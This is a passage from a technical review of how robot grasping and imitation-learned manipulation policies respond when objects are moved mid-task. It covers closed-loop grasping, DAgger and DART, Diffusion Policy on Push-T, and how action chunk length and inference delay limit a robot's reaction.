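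GG-CNN's cycle was about ten times as fast as the earlier controller's, but it had no clear advantage in the shifted pile. This may be because the objects moved only once and the earlier controller, whose runs took 20 to 30 seconds each, had plenty of time to find them again.

Morrison and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop control in a separate experiment, where the arm's movements were inaccurate. At the start of each attempt, they drew random errors that distorted every velocity command, so an instruction to move straight down also pushed the gripper sideways. At the highest setting, these errors had a standard deviation of 15% of the commanded velocity. Over the 170 mm final descent of an open-loop grasp, that produces a sideways error with a standard deviation of 25.5 mm.

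Open-loop success fell to 38% in the worst case, while closed-loop success fell to 68% on adversarial objects and 73% on household objects. This is direct evidence that feedback helped, though the errors were in the robot's movements and the object did not move.

### The last few centimetres

Even with feedback, the inaccurate arm missed more often. The depth camera gave no accurate readings within 150 mm, so the program stopped updating the target when the gripper was about 70 mm from the object. At the highest error setting, 70 mm of uncorrected travel leaves a sideways error with a standard deviation of about 10.5 mm, enough to spoil a precise grasp.

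The same limitation kept the robot from responding to late movements in the displacement test. The camera started about 400 mm above the table, so very roughly the last fifth of the descent was uncorrected. The protocol required the tester to move the object after the attempt began, but it set no latest time and did not vary the timing systematically. The 88% figure therefore applies to movements that ended while the robot could still correct for them. If the tester had waited until the fingers were 5 cm from the object, the robot would probably have failed nearly every time.

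Similarly, Viereck and colleagues' controller stopped when an object came within 14 cm of the sensor, and the hand then made a fixed grasping motion.

In *Control of the Final-Phase of Closed-Loop Visual Grasping using Image-Based Visual Servoing*, Haviland, Dayoub and Corke (2020) switched to the camera's ordinary colour image when its depth readings failed. Before the switch, the program uses the depth data to predict how the object should look from the right grasping position. It then steers the robot until the colour image matches this prediction. This works if the object moves slightly, but at such close range a larger movement takes it out of the camera's view.

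*DGBench* (Burgess-Limerick, Lehnert and colleagues, 2022, a team that included two of GG-CNN's developers) described existing evidence on grasping moving objects as "largely anecdotal". Several earlier tests, including those with GG-CNN and Viereck and colleagues' controller, had stopped the object before the final phase. DGBench instead tests grasping with a motorised platform that changes direction at random about every 50 mm and keeps moving until the fingers close.

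When a 30 mm cube moved at 200 mm per second, an ordinary wrist camera kept it in view for the whole trial in only 20% of trials. Two cameras aimed between the fingers did so in 95%, but the robot picked up the cube in only 55%. In about 40% of trials, the robot failed even though the cube stayed in view, because the cube escaped the closing fingers or the fingers knocked it off the platform.

### Objects that keep moving

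GG-CNN's velocity law also explains why following a constantly moving object is harder than reaching one that has moved once. If the object moves at a steady speed u, its motion widens the gap between it and the gripper at rate u, while the controller closes the gap at λ times its current size. The gap settles at u/λ rather than zero. With λ at 1 per second, an object moving at 45 mm per second stays 45 mm ahead of the gripper. A larger λ reduces the lag but can make the arm overshoot if the images arrive late.

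Systems that grasp moving objects usually predict the object's motion, as in the model train experiment. In *Dynamic Grasping with Reachability and Motion Awareness* (2021), removing motion prediction lowered performance more than removing any other component. On a real conveyor belt moving at 4.46 cm per second, the full system picked up one object in 4 of 5 attempts, a second in 5 of 5, and a can only slightly narrower than the open gripper in 3 of 5.

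Continuous motion is still difficult for recent policies. *DynamicVLA* (2026) introduces a VLA designed for moving objects. It succeeded in 60.5%, 38.5% and 40.5% of trials in three groups of tasks where earlier VLAs rarely succeeded. Its largest gain over the strongest earlier VLA was 33 percentage points, in long sequences. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is staying coordinated with an object as it keeps moving, more than reacting to it once.

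*DynaHOI* (2026), a benchmark in which a hand has to catch moving targets, reports even lower success rates. The best existing policy, GR00T N1.5, aligned the hand with the target in 27.9% of trials and completed the grasp in 3.5% of those, or about 1% overall. These results don't show that GG-CNN was the better system, because it had to find an object that had stopped moving and used a controller built solely for grasping.

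Testers also still disturb objects by hand. *Adaptive Vision-Language Grasping via Composable Foundation Priors and Generalizable Grasp Synthesis* (2026) describes trials with fast movement, continuous blocking of the view, and simultaneous shifts and rotations. Each condition used ten objects, with five attempts per object. The robot follows instructions given in words and updates its grasp five times a second, the same rate as Viereck and colleagues' 2017 controller.

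### What happened after the fingers closed

The early displacement tests ended almost as soon as the robot had grasped an object. In the GG-CNN trials, an attempt succeeded if the gripper lifted the object to the starting height. Nobody pulled or knocked the object out of the gripper during the lift, and an accidental slip counted as a failure. In the undisturbed pile, slips accounted for five of the eight failures of Viereck and colleagues' controller.

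The robots did try again in the pile experiments, but each new attempt began from the starting position above the table and counted as a separate trial. The experimenters ended a run after three failures in a row. The robot therefore never had to register that its gripper was empty and choose to go back. (QT-Opt, a reinforcement-learned grasping system from 2018, did regrasp objects that its own first attempt had moved, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note.)

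The whole task was to lift an object, so a tester couldn't undo a finished step or move an object to disrupt a later one. The controller also needed little memory, because the current depth image showed nearly everything required to choose the next movement.

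## Can policies that imitate demonstrations correct a disturbance they never saw?

GG-CNN followed a moved object because its designers built the correction into its velocity law. A policy trained by plain imitation, also called *behaviour cloning*, has no such law. It must learn any correction from its demonstrations, and most demonstrations include no disturbances.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

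Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used a human player's laps to train a program to steer a kart around a video-game track that floats in space. The program kept falling off. Adding more laps didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of how to recover from the program's mistakes.

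The same problem appeared in a Super Mario game. The expert, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there because the expert had never been in that position.

This is compounding error again, and a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell limits its cost. Let J be the expected total cost of an attempt lasting T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learned policy π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

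J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

On some tasks the extra cost really does grow this fast.

### Having an expert label the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns from the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs, and a computer records the states it reaches.
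3. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

After 15 rounds, with one lap of new data per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. Mario learned to get free of obstacles. He got slightly further when the expert also controlled him some of the time in the early rounds (an average distance of 3,030 per stage instead of 2,980), probably because the data otherwise contained many near-identical examples of him stuck.

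Errors now cost less. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small steering error adds little, because the expert can steer back. Knocking a cup off the table may add a cost at every remaining step. In that case u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

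*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three difficulties with using DAgger on a real robot: people find it tedious to supply corrections for a robot they aren't steering, a half-trained policy may move the robot dangerously, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computation.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

DART adds random noise to a person's commands while they steer the robot through a demonstration, so the arm drifts and the person has to keep correcting it. The policy learns from the commands the person intended, without the noise, and these include many corrections.

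The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make. DART estimates these by comparing the actions of a preliminary policy, π̂, with those of the demonstrator, π*, in the demonstrated states x_t:

Σ = (1/T) E[ Σ_t (π̂(x_t) − π*(x_t)) (π̂(x_t) − π*(x_t))ᵀ ]

The Σ on the left is the noise covariance, which sets how large the noise is in each direction. If the preliminary policy errs more sideways than forward, the demonstrator receives more sideways noise. The program then scales the noise to match the final policy's expected total error.

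Laskey and colleagues tested this on a Toyota robot that had to push food packages aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. Policies trained without added noise succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained with DART's noise. With twice that noise, policies succeeded 72% of the time, perhaps because the demonstrators found the robot harder to control.

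A trial counted as a success once the robot had identified the bottle and cleared a path to it. The robot then made the final grasp with a motion planned in advance. Nobody disturbed the robot during the tests, so the 30-point gain shows that the policy coped better with its own errors. Noise in the commands mostly produces states close to the demonstrated path, so it would prepare a policy for a light knock on the arm, but would probably prepare it less well for a tester sliding a cup across the table.

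### How Diffusion Policy corrects its course

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced the best-known diffusion policy. During training, a computer adds noise to demonstrated action sequences and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the robot's observations. To produce a motion, the policy cleans a random sequence A^K over K rounds:

A^(k−1) = α(A^k − γ ε_θ(O_t, A^k, k) + random noise)

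ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current sequence, O_t is the latest observation, and α and γ set the size of each correction. Every round uses O_t, so the finished sequence depends on where the camera images show the objects.

In the main real-robot experiment, the policy predicts 16 actions from its two latest observations, carries out six of them, and then predicts again. At ten actions a second, it uses new observations about every 0.6 seconds. The two observations cover only a fraction of a second, so the policy has almost no memory, and after a tester moves a block, the next prediction starts from the new position.

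Chi and colleagues include a piece of control theory that shows why the fresh look matters. Suppose the demonstrator always follows the rule a = −Ks, where s is the distance from the goal, and the system obeys s_(t+1) = As_t + Ba_t plus random disturbances. A policy that learned this perfectly would predict, for the action t′ steps ahead,

a_(t+t′) = −K(A − BK)^t′ s_t

The disturbances average to zero, so they do not appear in the prediction. Each action is planned as if nothing unexpected will happen before it.

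For example, take A = B = 1 and K = 0.5, so that each action halves the distance to the goal. From 8 cm away, the policy plans moves of 4, 2, 1 cm and so on. If a tester adds 6 cm after the first move, the robot is 10 cm away, but the rest of the plan covers only 4 cm. The robot ends up 6 cm short, which is the size of the disturbance. If the policy instead makes a new prediction from 10 cm, it plans a 5 cm move followed by smaller ones that together remove the whole error.

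This policy can correct disturbances it never saw because it has learned the demonstrator's rule. A network trained on camera images and about a hundred demonstrations may not learn anything like a rule.

### Three disturbances on the Push-T task

In the *Push-T* task, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped target on a table and then moves its tip to a separate end zone. A trial succeeded if the final overlap between block and target was at least as large as in the worst human demonstration. The policy, trained on 136 demonstrations, succeeded in 19 of 20 undisturbed trials (95%), compared with 20% for the best version of LSTM-GMM, an older recurrent policy.

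Chi and colleagues also disturbed the robot in three ways.

| Disturbance | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| A waving hand blocked the front camera for 3 seconds | The arm moved a little jerkily but stayed on course and pushed the block into position |
| A person shifted the block while the robot was making fine adjustments | The robot immediately began pushing from the opposite direction |
| A person moved the block after the robot had finished pushing and was heading for the end zone | The robot turned back, returned the block to the target, and then went on to the end zone |

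The camera test was milder than it may sound, because the hand blocked only one of the policy's two cameras. Turning back from the end zone is the most impressive of the three responses, because the robot had to resume a stage it had already completed.

All three took place in an episode separate from the 20 counted trials. Chi and colleagues give no success rate for them and no distance for the shifts. Even if they count as three independent trials of one skill, with no failed attempts left out, they establish little about reliability, because a policy that recovers only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three trials about 5% of the time. The 95% figure doesn't measure recovery, because nobody touched the block in the 20 counted trials.

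Results from the paper's other tasks are mixed. The policy coped when someone moved pizza dough by hand while the robot was pouring or spreading sauce, though the paper again reports no count. In a mug-turning task, it sometimes picked up a mug it had dropped, which Chi and colleagues say nobody had demonstrated. But in a task where two arms unroll a mat, the policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The main cause of failure was a missed first grasp, after which the robot got stuck repeating the same movement.

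One plausible explanation is that a missed grasp leaves the scene looking almost the same, so the policy receives nearly the same images and makes nearly the same attempt. Shifting a block changes both the images and the push needed.

### Was the behaviour new?

Chi and colleagues note that nobody had demonstrated the return from the end zone, and they suggest that the policy may be able to "synthesize novel behavior" in response to observations it has not encountered.

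The demonstrations may still have contained most of what the robot needed. Before each one, the operator pushed or tossed the block onto the table at random, so the policy trained on many block positions. Lining up a T-shaped block also takes repeated small pushes from different sides, so the training data probably often showed the block slightly out of place with the arm close by. Shifting the block during fine adjustment created the same kind of situation.

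The return from the end zone is more likely to be new behavior. The operator moves the arm there only when the block is in place, so the training data should contain few moments when the arm is leaving and the block is off target. But if some demonstrations began with the arm near the end zone, the training data included examples of going from there to a misplaced block. The paper describes how the operator varied the block's starting position but does not mention the arm's.

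Whether a behaviour is new also depends on how long a stretch of actions "behaviour" refers to. The whole sequence of leaving, turning back and pushing again may be new even if every short chunk of actions in it closely copies a demonstration.

There is evidence for such copying. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and left a square in the middle of the table empty. They then placed the cup between the training positions, in the empty square and outside the fixed camera's view, and measured how closely the policy's actions matched the demonstrations:

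S = 1 − d(a, a₁) / d(a₁, a₂)

Here a is the action sequence the policy produced, a₁ is the closest demonstrated sequence, a₂ is the second closest, and d is the average distance between two sequences. A perfect copy scores 1, and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5.

The policy reproduced one of the demonstrations almost exactly in every condition, even when the experimenters fed it pictures of a cat or a dog. If it had learned a general rule, it should have blended neighbouring demonstrations when the cup stood between them. The score measures only how closely the policy copies a demonstration, so a policy can score close to 1 and still miss the cup.

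He and colleagues argue that a policy can copy demonstrations and still react to changes, because at each new prediction it can switch to the demonstration that best matches the current image. They built an explicit lookup table that works this way, and it matched the diffusion policy on fairly small datasets with about 0.3% of the computing time. On Push-T, a shifted block might simply lead the policy to switch to a demonstration with the block in roughly that place.

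Their experiment covered a simpler task with far fewer demonstrations, so it doesn't settle what happened on Push-T. Experimenters could test this better by recording the positions of the arm and block throughout the 136 demonstrations, deleting every stretch in which the arm is near the end zone and the block is off target, and training a new policy on the rest. Another policy, trained after deleting the same amount of data at random, would show the effect of having less data.

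The tester would then move the block by fixed distances while each policy was heading for the end zone, perhaps 50 times per policy. If the policy trained without the relevant examples turned back about as often as the other, it could not be relying on demonstrations of that situation. The similarity score would show whether its individual action chunks were copies, and a lookup table run through the same trials would show how often copying alone is enough to recover.

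### Counted trials with a drifting block

No published experiment of this kind appears to exist for Push-T, but *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a diffusion policy performs in simulation when the block is disturbed. The policy learned from 200 human demonstrations in which nothing disturbed the block. During testing, the simulator shifted the block by a fixed amount at every step, either always in the same direction or in a random direction that changed every 50 steps.

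Wu and colleagues used 50 starting positions and stopped each run when the block covered more than 95% of the target or after 300 steps (30 seconds). They compared four ways of running the policy.

| Method | No disturbance | Constant direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction every 8 steps | 88.4% | 58.2% | 52.8% |
| New prediction every step | 84.6% | 76.1% | 61.6% |
| New prediction every step, averaged with earlier ones | 81.0% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
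| New prediction every 8 steps, with a correction at each step (DCDP) | 92.5% | 77.6% | 71.9% |

The policy succeeded more than half the time under a disturbance absent from its training data, even though it made a new prediction only every eighth step. Plain imitation can therefore produce corrections even when no one has demonstrated a response to a disturbance. Success still fell sharply, by 30 percentage points under a constant drift and 36 under a random one.

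Predicting at every step cut the loss under constant drift to 8.5 points, so much of the original loss came from acting on old images. (The number of actions a policy carries out before predicting again is its *execution horizon*.) Under random drift the loss was still 23 points, and predicting more often also lowered success when nothing disturbed the block. Wu and colleagues suspect that successive predictions did not join up smoothly.

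The paper's own method, DCDP, adds a small network that adjusts each planned action using recent images. This network also trained only on demonstrations with undisturbed blocks, so its gain of 19 points under both kinds of drift came from using newer information.

The paper does not give the size of the shift, so another laboratory could not reproduce the same difficulty. One run from each of the 50 starting positions, scored as success or failure, could only produce multiples of 2%. Figures like 76.1% must therefore come from repeated runs or some form of partial credit, and the paper does not explain which. The block also drifts continuously, so the task is closer to tracking a moving target than to recovering from a single shove. Wu and colleagues also tried DCDP on a real robot with a moving cup, and report better adaptation but no success rates.

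Pakdamansavoji tested ten policies, including two diffusion policies, MoDE and 3D Diffuser Actor, with single changes in the middle of a task. All ten completed the interrupted instruction less often than they did without a change, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. The loss was smaller than in Wu and colleagues' simulation, but Pakdamansavoji's changes included new lighting and added distractors, many of which leave the original motion usable.

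### What about ACT?

There is little evidence on how ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), the 2023 imitation-learned policy that made action chunks common, responds to mid-task perturbations. Wu and colleagues' comparison included ACT's averaging method, which combines overlapping predictions to smooth the motion. On the drifting block, averaging did better than waiting eight steps but worse than using each new prediction alone, presumably because the older predictions were still aimed at the block's earlier position. The comparison used a different policy, so it provides only weak evidence about ACT itself.

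*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) tested ACT with randomised object poses. Its success rate fell by an average of 21.8% in single-arm tasks and 40.9% in two-arm tasks, compared with 12.9% and 51.4% for the VLA π0.5. The poses appear to have varied only at the start of a task, not during it. Yu and Qiu included ACT in their trials on the low-cost SO-101 arm, but they counted recoveries from the policy's own errors.

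## How do action chunks and inference delay limit reaction?

A policy that can correct an error may still respond too late, because the robot is carrying out actions that the policy predicted before the error arose. The delay depends partly on the *execution horizon* (s), the number of actions the robot carries out per prediction. This can be much shorter than the *prediction horizon* (H), the number of actions in a chunk. In tests in *RESETTLE* (2026), the FastWAM policy predicts 32 actions and the robot carries out only the first five.

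### Why policies predict chunks

A large network may need a tenth of a second or more to compute its output, so predicting many actions at once saves a lot of computation. Actions predicted together also tend to form a smooth motion, while a policy that replans at every step might alternate between two equally good ways around an obstacle.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this smoothness explains why chunks raise success rates. They trained diffusion policies on 90 simulated LIBERO tasks and compared chunked policies with *delayed* ones, which compute a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed policies did at least as well as the chunked ones. The demonstrators' actions were also easier to predict from the image ten steps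 earlier than from the current one, which suggests that people respond to what they see with a delay.

Acting on old observations therefore does little harm in an undisturbed task, and may even help, so success rates from undisturbed trials can fail to reflect the harm done by long chunks. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 93.0% to 94.9% of undisturbed LIBERO trials whether it carried out 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 actions per prediction.

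### How old the observations get

*Inference* is the computation that turns an observation into actions. In *synchronous* inference, the robot finishes its current actions and then waits while the policy computes the next chunk. In *asynchronous* inference, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving.

If inference takes τ seconds and the robot carries out f actions per second, the observation behind the last action has reached this age by the time the action ends:

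age = τ + s/f

If the robot carries out 15 actions at 20 Hz after 0.1 seconds of inference, the actions take 0.75 seconds and the observation is 0.85 seconds old when they end. An object on a belt moving at 5 cm per second travels 4.25 cm in that time, which is enough for many grippers to miss it. At 30 Hz, the same 15 actions take 0.5 seconds, so the observation is 0.6 seconds old at the end and the object travels 3 cm.

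If a tester moves a cup just after a synchronous 20 Hz robot takes an image, the robot takes its next image 0.85 seconds later and needs another 0.1 seconds to compute a response, for a total delay of 0.95 seconds. If the tester moves the cup just before the image, the response can begin after 0.1 seconds. The same policy can therefore look quick or slow depending on when the tester acts.

Asynchronous inference removes the pause between chunks, but doesn't by itself make the observations more recent. In this example, the last action is still based on an image 0.85 seconds old, because the robot had to capture that image before the previous chunk ended. Removing the pause helps more when execution horizons are short. A synchronous robot that executes two actions at a time would stand still half the time, moving for 0.1 seconds and then waiting for 0.1 seconds.

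Faster computation also does little to speed up a robot's reactions when it carries out long chunks. *REACT* (2026), which introduces a method for updating chunks as they run, reports that π0.5 takes 67 milliseconds for inference on a desktop graphics card and 1.67 seconds to carry out 50 actions at 30 Hz. Halving the inference time raises the number of observations the policy uses from 0.58 to 0.59 per second. Carrying out only ten actions per prediction instead raises it to 2.5 per second.

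### Testing the settings on moving objects

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied these settings for π0.5 in two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm. The arm had to place a cylinder in a moving cup, grasp a rolling can, and pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. These tasks mainly test tracking, not recovery from a single disturbance.

When a separate policy was trained for each prediction horizon, the best horizon was one second of motion in both simulators, which is 25 actions in the one running at 25 Hz and 30 actions in the one running at 30 Hz.

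The best execution horizon depended on how long the policy had trained. Li and colleagues compared two *checkpoints*, or saved versions of a network, from 1,000 and 5,000 steps of training on the conveyor task. Each policy made 45 attempts per setting, five for each combination of three belt conditions and three cube positions. The table includes these results and the main comparisons between ways of running the policy, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

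| Conveyor-belt test | Successes |
|---|---|
| 1,000-step checkpoint at its best execution horizon (5) | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| 5,000-step checkpoint at its best execution horizon (15) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Each of two synchronous policies, execution horizon 10 | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Asynchronous methods, execution horizon 10 | 12 to 15 of 20 (60–75%) |
| ABPolicy on the fast belt, at 20 Hz and then 30 Hz | 2 of 15, then 14 of 15 |
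| FASTER on the fast belt, at 20 Hz and then 30 Hz | 0 of 15, then 5 of 15 |

The gap between 20% and 60–75% is too large to be chance, even with only 20 trials per method. Other differences between the methods could explain some of it, but Li and colleagues also ran one of the synchronous policies asynchronously, which allows a closer comparison. That policy, PUMA, is a version of π0.5 that also receives information about recent motion in the images. When run asynchronously, it succeeded in 60–70% of trials at every execution horizon they tried.

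FASTER improves asynchronous control by delivering the first actions of a chunk before the rest are ready, while ABPolicy does so by fitting a smooth curve through past and future actions. In a separate task with stationary objects, FASTER delivered its first action in about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 0.33 seconds for real-time chunking, a method for joining chunks smoothly. But FASTER and real-time chunking performed equally well on the conveyor, and ABPolicy did best. Li and colleagues conclude that a fresh action helps only if the arm can move into it without a jump.

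They attribute the gains at 30 Hz to shorter chunks, which give the object less time to move before the next observation. But people recorded the demonstrations at 20 Hz, and each action is a target position, so playing the actions at 30 Hz also requires the arm to move 1.5 times as fast. A faster arm may have caught more cubes even if its images were just as old.

The conveyor moved at controlled speeds, but a person pulled the cup with a rope and rolled the can by hand, so the motion in those two tasks was not identical across methods.

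### Why replanning more often can stall a policy

A shorter execution horizon keeps observations more recent, but it can also make the policy perform worse. The 5,000-step checkpoint did better executing 15 actions per chunk than five because it barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. With a short horizon, the robot stopped near the beginning of the chunk, took an almost identical image, and got another chunk that started slowly.

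Suppose the first four actions in every chunk produce almost no motion. A robot that executes five actions per prediction gets one useful action out of five. One that executes 15 gets 11 useful actions, so it makes progress more than three times as fast.

The timing data fit this explanation. In the 5,000-step checkpoint's successful trials, the robot averaged 15.1 seconds and 61 predictions with an execution horizon of five, and 8.6 seconds and about 12 predictions with a horizon of 15. Both sets of trials used asynchronous inference, so pauses for computation can't explain the difference.

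*REACT* describes similar stalls in tasks that involve sustained contact. Two robots each tried to unscrew a bottle cap, with 30 trials per robot. When π0.5 carried out all 50 predicted actions, the robots succeeded in 36% and 57% of trials. When it carried out only the first ten, neither robot ever succeeded. The arm kept returning to grasp the cap instead of twisting it, since the scene after ten actions looked much as it had before. Across all the real-robot tasks, the shorter horizon lowered the success rate from 58.7% to 35.9%.

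A disturbance could break this kind of stall, because moving the cup changes the image. The execution horizon that works best in undisturbed trials may therefore be too long for recovery.

The evidence is mixed on whether letting the policy choose when to predict again helps. Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) samples several chunks and stops early where they disagree. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that AAC raised π0.5's success on undisturbed LIBERO tasks from 97.0% to 97.9%. On Li and colleagues' conveyor, AAC never beat the best fixed horizon in 45 trials. Sampling extra chunks had roughly doubled the wait for the first action, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds.

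Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement is the wrong signal. The sampled chunks may disagree because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image doesn't help, or they may agree just before an object moves away. The second problem applies directly to mid-task perturbations because the policy usually has no warning that a tester is about to intervene.

### Real-time chunking

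Asynchronous inference can make the arm jerk between chunks, because the new chunk may not start where the old one left the arm. *Real-time chunking* (RTC), which Black, Galliker and Levine introduced in 2025, generates each new chunk as a continuation of the old one.

Suppose a chunk has 20 actions, the robot has carried out 10 of them, and inference takes as long as two actions. The version Li and colleagues used generates the next chunk as follows.

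1. The program sends the policy the latest observation, the ten remaining actions and an estimate of the delay.
2. The robot carries out the next two old actions while the policy computes.
3. As the policy removes noise from the new chunk, the program steers its first two actions strongly toward those two old ones, which the robot will have finished by the time the chunk is ready.
4. The program steers the next eight actions toward the old plan with decreasing strength and leaves the last ten free.

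After a tester moves a cup, the old plan still leads to where the cup was. Steering the new chunk toward that plan should make the robot change direction more smoothly but somewhat more slowly.

Results for RTC vary widely. It was one of the asynchronous methods that succeeded in Li and colleagues' conveyor test. In *DynamicVLA*'s simulated tests, it made motion slightly smoother but barely changed the success rate, which was 39.8% with RTC and 39.7% when the robot simply switched to each new chunk. In *REACT*, π0.5 succeeded in 17.7% of real-robot trials with a related version of RTC, compared with 58.7% when it carried out whole chunks.

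The experiments differ too much for these figures to show how well RTC works. *REACT* used a version that requires extra training, tested it mostly on stationary objects, and requested a new chunk every ten actions. That interval lowered success even without RTC, so it probably caused some of the loss.

### Discarding actions that arrive too late

*DynamicVLA* addresses a different timing error. When a policy predicts 20 actions from an image, the first action is meant for the moment the image was captured. That moment has passed by the time the chunk is ready, so if the robot starts from the first action, it carries out every action late.

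The DynamicVLA policy runs at 25 Hz and takes 0.226 seconds, or about six action steps, to compute a chunk, so it discards the first six actions of each chunk. It also starts computing the next chunk as soon as the last one is finished, and newer actions replace older ones meant for the same moment. The paper tested the two changes separately in simulation, with 1,800 trials for the full system.

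| | Keep late actions | Discard late actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each chunk to finish before computing the next | 30.3% | 36.1% |
| Compute continuously | 39.7% | 47.1% |

Each change helps with or without the other. However, the method needs fast inference. If a chunk has n actions and inference takes m steps, discarding m actions leaves n − m, which must cover another m steps until the next chunk arrives. The robot therefore avoids gaps only if n ≥ 2m.

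With a slower image encoder, inference took 0.523 seconds, or about 13 steps. A chunk of 20 actions leaves only seven usable ones to cover those 13 steps, so the robot runs out of actions. The success rate with this encoder was 28.9%, though the encoders may also differ in how well they represent the scene.

Discarding late actions keeps the remaining ones on schedule, but each action is still based on an observation at least six steps old. That may be one reason the policy did less well with sudden disturbances. In the benchmark's category for pushes, collisions and sensor noise, it succeeded in 26.5% of 200 trials, compared with 20% for the best earlier policies, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage was much larger in most of the other categories, where its success rate was often more than double that of any earlier policy.

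### Updating a chunk while it waits

*REACT* keeps a long plan but revises it before the robot carries it out. An ordinary flow-matching policy turns random noise into a finished action chunk in about ten rounds, all based on one observation. *REACT* spreads these rounds over successive observations.

It divides 50 actions into five blocks of ten. The front block is nearly free of noise, the last block is pure noise, and those between have intermediate amounts. At each update, the policy takes in the latest available observation o and removes one-fifth of the noise from every block:

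x_new = x − (1/5) v(x, τ, o)

Here x is the whole sequence, τ is the noise level of each block, and v is the network's estimate of the direction from clean actions to noise. The front block is now ready, so the robot executes it. The other blocks move forward one place, and a new block of noise is added at the end. Every block goes through five updates before the robot executes it, and each update uses a newer observation.

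At 30 Hz, the robot finishes a block every third of a second. The full system processes images in parallel to avoid waiting for them, and uses the most recent result, which is 0.23 seconds old on average and 0.42 seconds at most. A sudden change can affect the next block, but that block has already gone through four updates based on older observations, which may limit how much the last update can change it.

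The paper measured reaction time with a simple game in which the robot pressed a key when a signal on a screen turned green. For comparison, a person watched for the signal and operated the same arm remotely.

| Who or what controlled the arm | Mean reaction time (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| π0.5, carrying out 50 actions per prediction | 1,505 ± 502 ms |
| π0.5, carrying out 10 actions per prediction | 768 ± 113 ms |
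| π0.5 with asynchronous inference and RTC | 747 ± 123 ms |
| REACT | 734 ± 94 ms |
| Human teleoperation | 705 ± 73 ms |

REACT was 29 milliseconds slower than the person. Most of the improvement came from carrying out ten actions per prediction instead of 50, which saved 737 milliseconds, while REACT saved another 34. The results don't include a trial count, so the small differences among the last three robot methods may be chance. All the times include the arm's movement, so the person's 705 milliseconds does not show how quickly someone can press a key by hand.

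REACT's advantage was clearer when the robot had to react and keep moving smoothly. When the robot had to pour rice and stop at a marked level, REACT succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 3% for π0.5 when it carried out 50 actions per prediction and 33% when it carried out ten.

The paper also shows what happens when someone suddenly moves a bowl while the robot is reaching for it. With 50 actions per prediction, the arm continued toward the old position before correcting. With ten, it changed course sooner but stopped and started. REACT, running without its parallel image processing, turned toward the new position more smoothly. The paper illustrates this test with individual runs and gives no success rates for it.

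### Feedback at every step within a chunk

Xue, Rigo and colleagues (2026), in *Tube Diffusion Policy*, let new observations change every action. Their policy, which uses touch sensors as well as cameras, generates only the first action of each chunk by diffusion. A faster calculation by the same network then updates the action at every step:

u ← u + v(u, t | h) Δt

Here u is the current action, h contains the latest observations, t is the position within the chunk, and v is the rate at which the action should change. During training, the target for v is

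v = dζ/dt − λ(u − ζ(t))

where ζ(t) is the demonstrated action at that moment. The first term follows the demonstration as it unfolds. The second pulls the action back when it strays, with a strength set by λ. The "tube" is the region around the demonstrated motion within which these small corrections should keep the robot.

The mathematical argument for this method assumes that deviations stay small. After a light knock, the step-by-step corrections may be enough. If a tester moves an object across the table, the robot may need a different motion altogether, and it has to wait for the next diffusion step to generate one. The diffusion step also matters in ordinary use, since removing it lowered the average score in a simulated version of Push-T from 96.1% to 84.3%.

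In undisturbed trials on a real robot hand, the method succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts each at turning an object on a table and opening a jar. An ordinary diffusion policy succeeded in 15 and 21. Xue and colleagues also bent the robot's thumb during the turning task and shifted the jar during the opening task. They show their policy adapting while the ordinary one gets stuck or continues its old motion, but they report no counts for either disturbance.

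### Chunk size and recovery

LIBERO-Recover, where trials begin after something has already gone wrong, shows most clearly how chunk size affects recovery. Liu and colleagues found that recovery success fell as chunk size rose from 4 to 32, in all four task groups and across different policies. Success generally dropped most at the larger sizes.

No one moves the objects during these trials, so the problem is already visible in the first observation. A long chunk can still do harm because the robot's own recovery attempt may go wrong. If the robot tries to pick up a fallen pot and the pot rolls, a policy with four-action chunks can respond much sooner than one with 32-action chunks. π0.5 scored nearly the same on undisturbed LIBERO tasks for horizons between two and ten, which suggests that ordinary success rates may not reveal this harm. But the two experiments used different policies and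 mostly different chunk sizes, so they don't measure how much more long chunks impair recovery than ordinary performance.

### What a recovery test has to report

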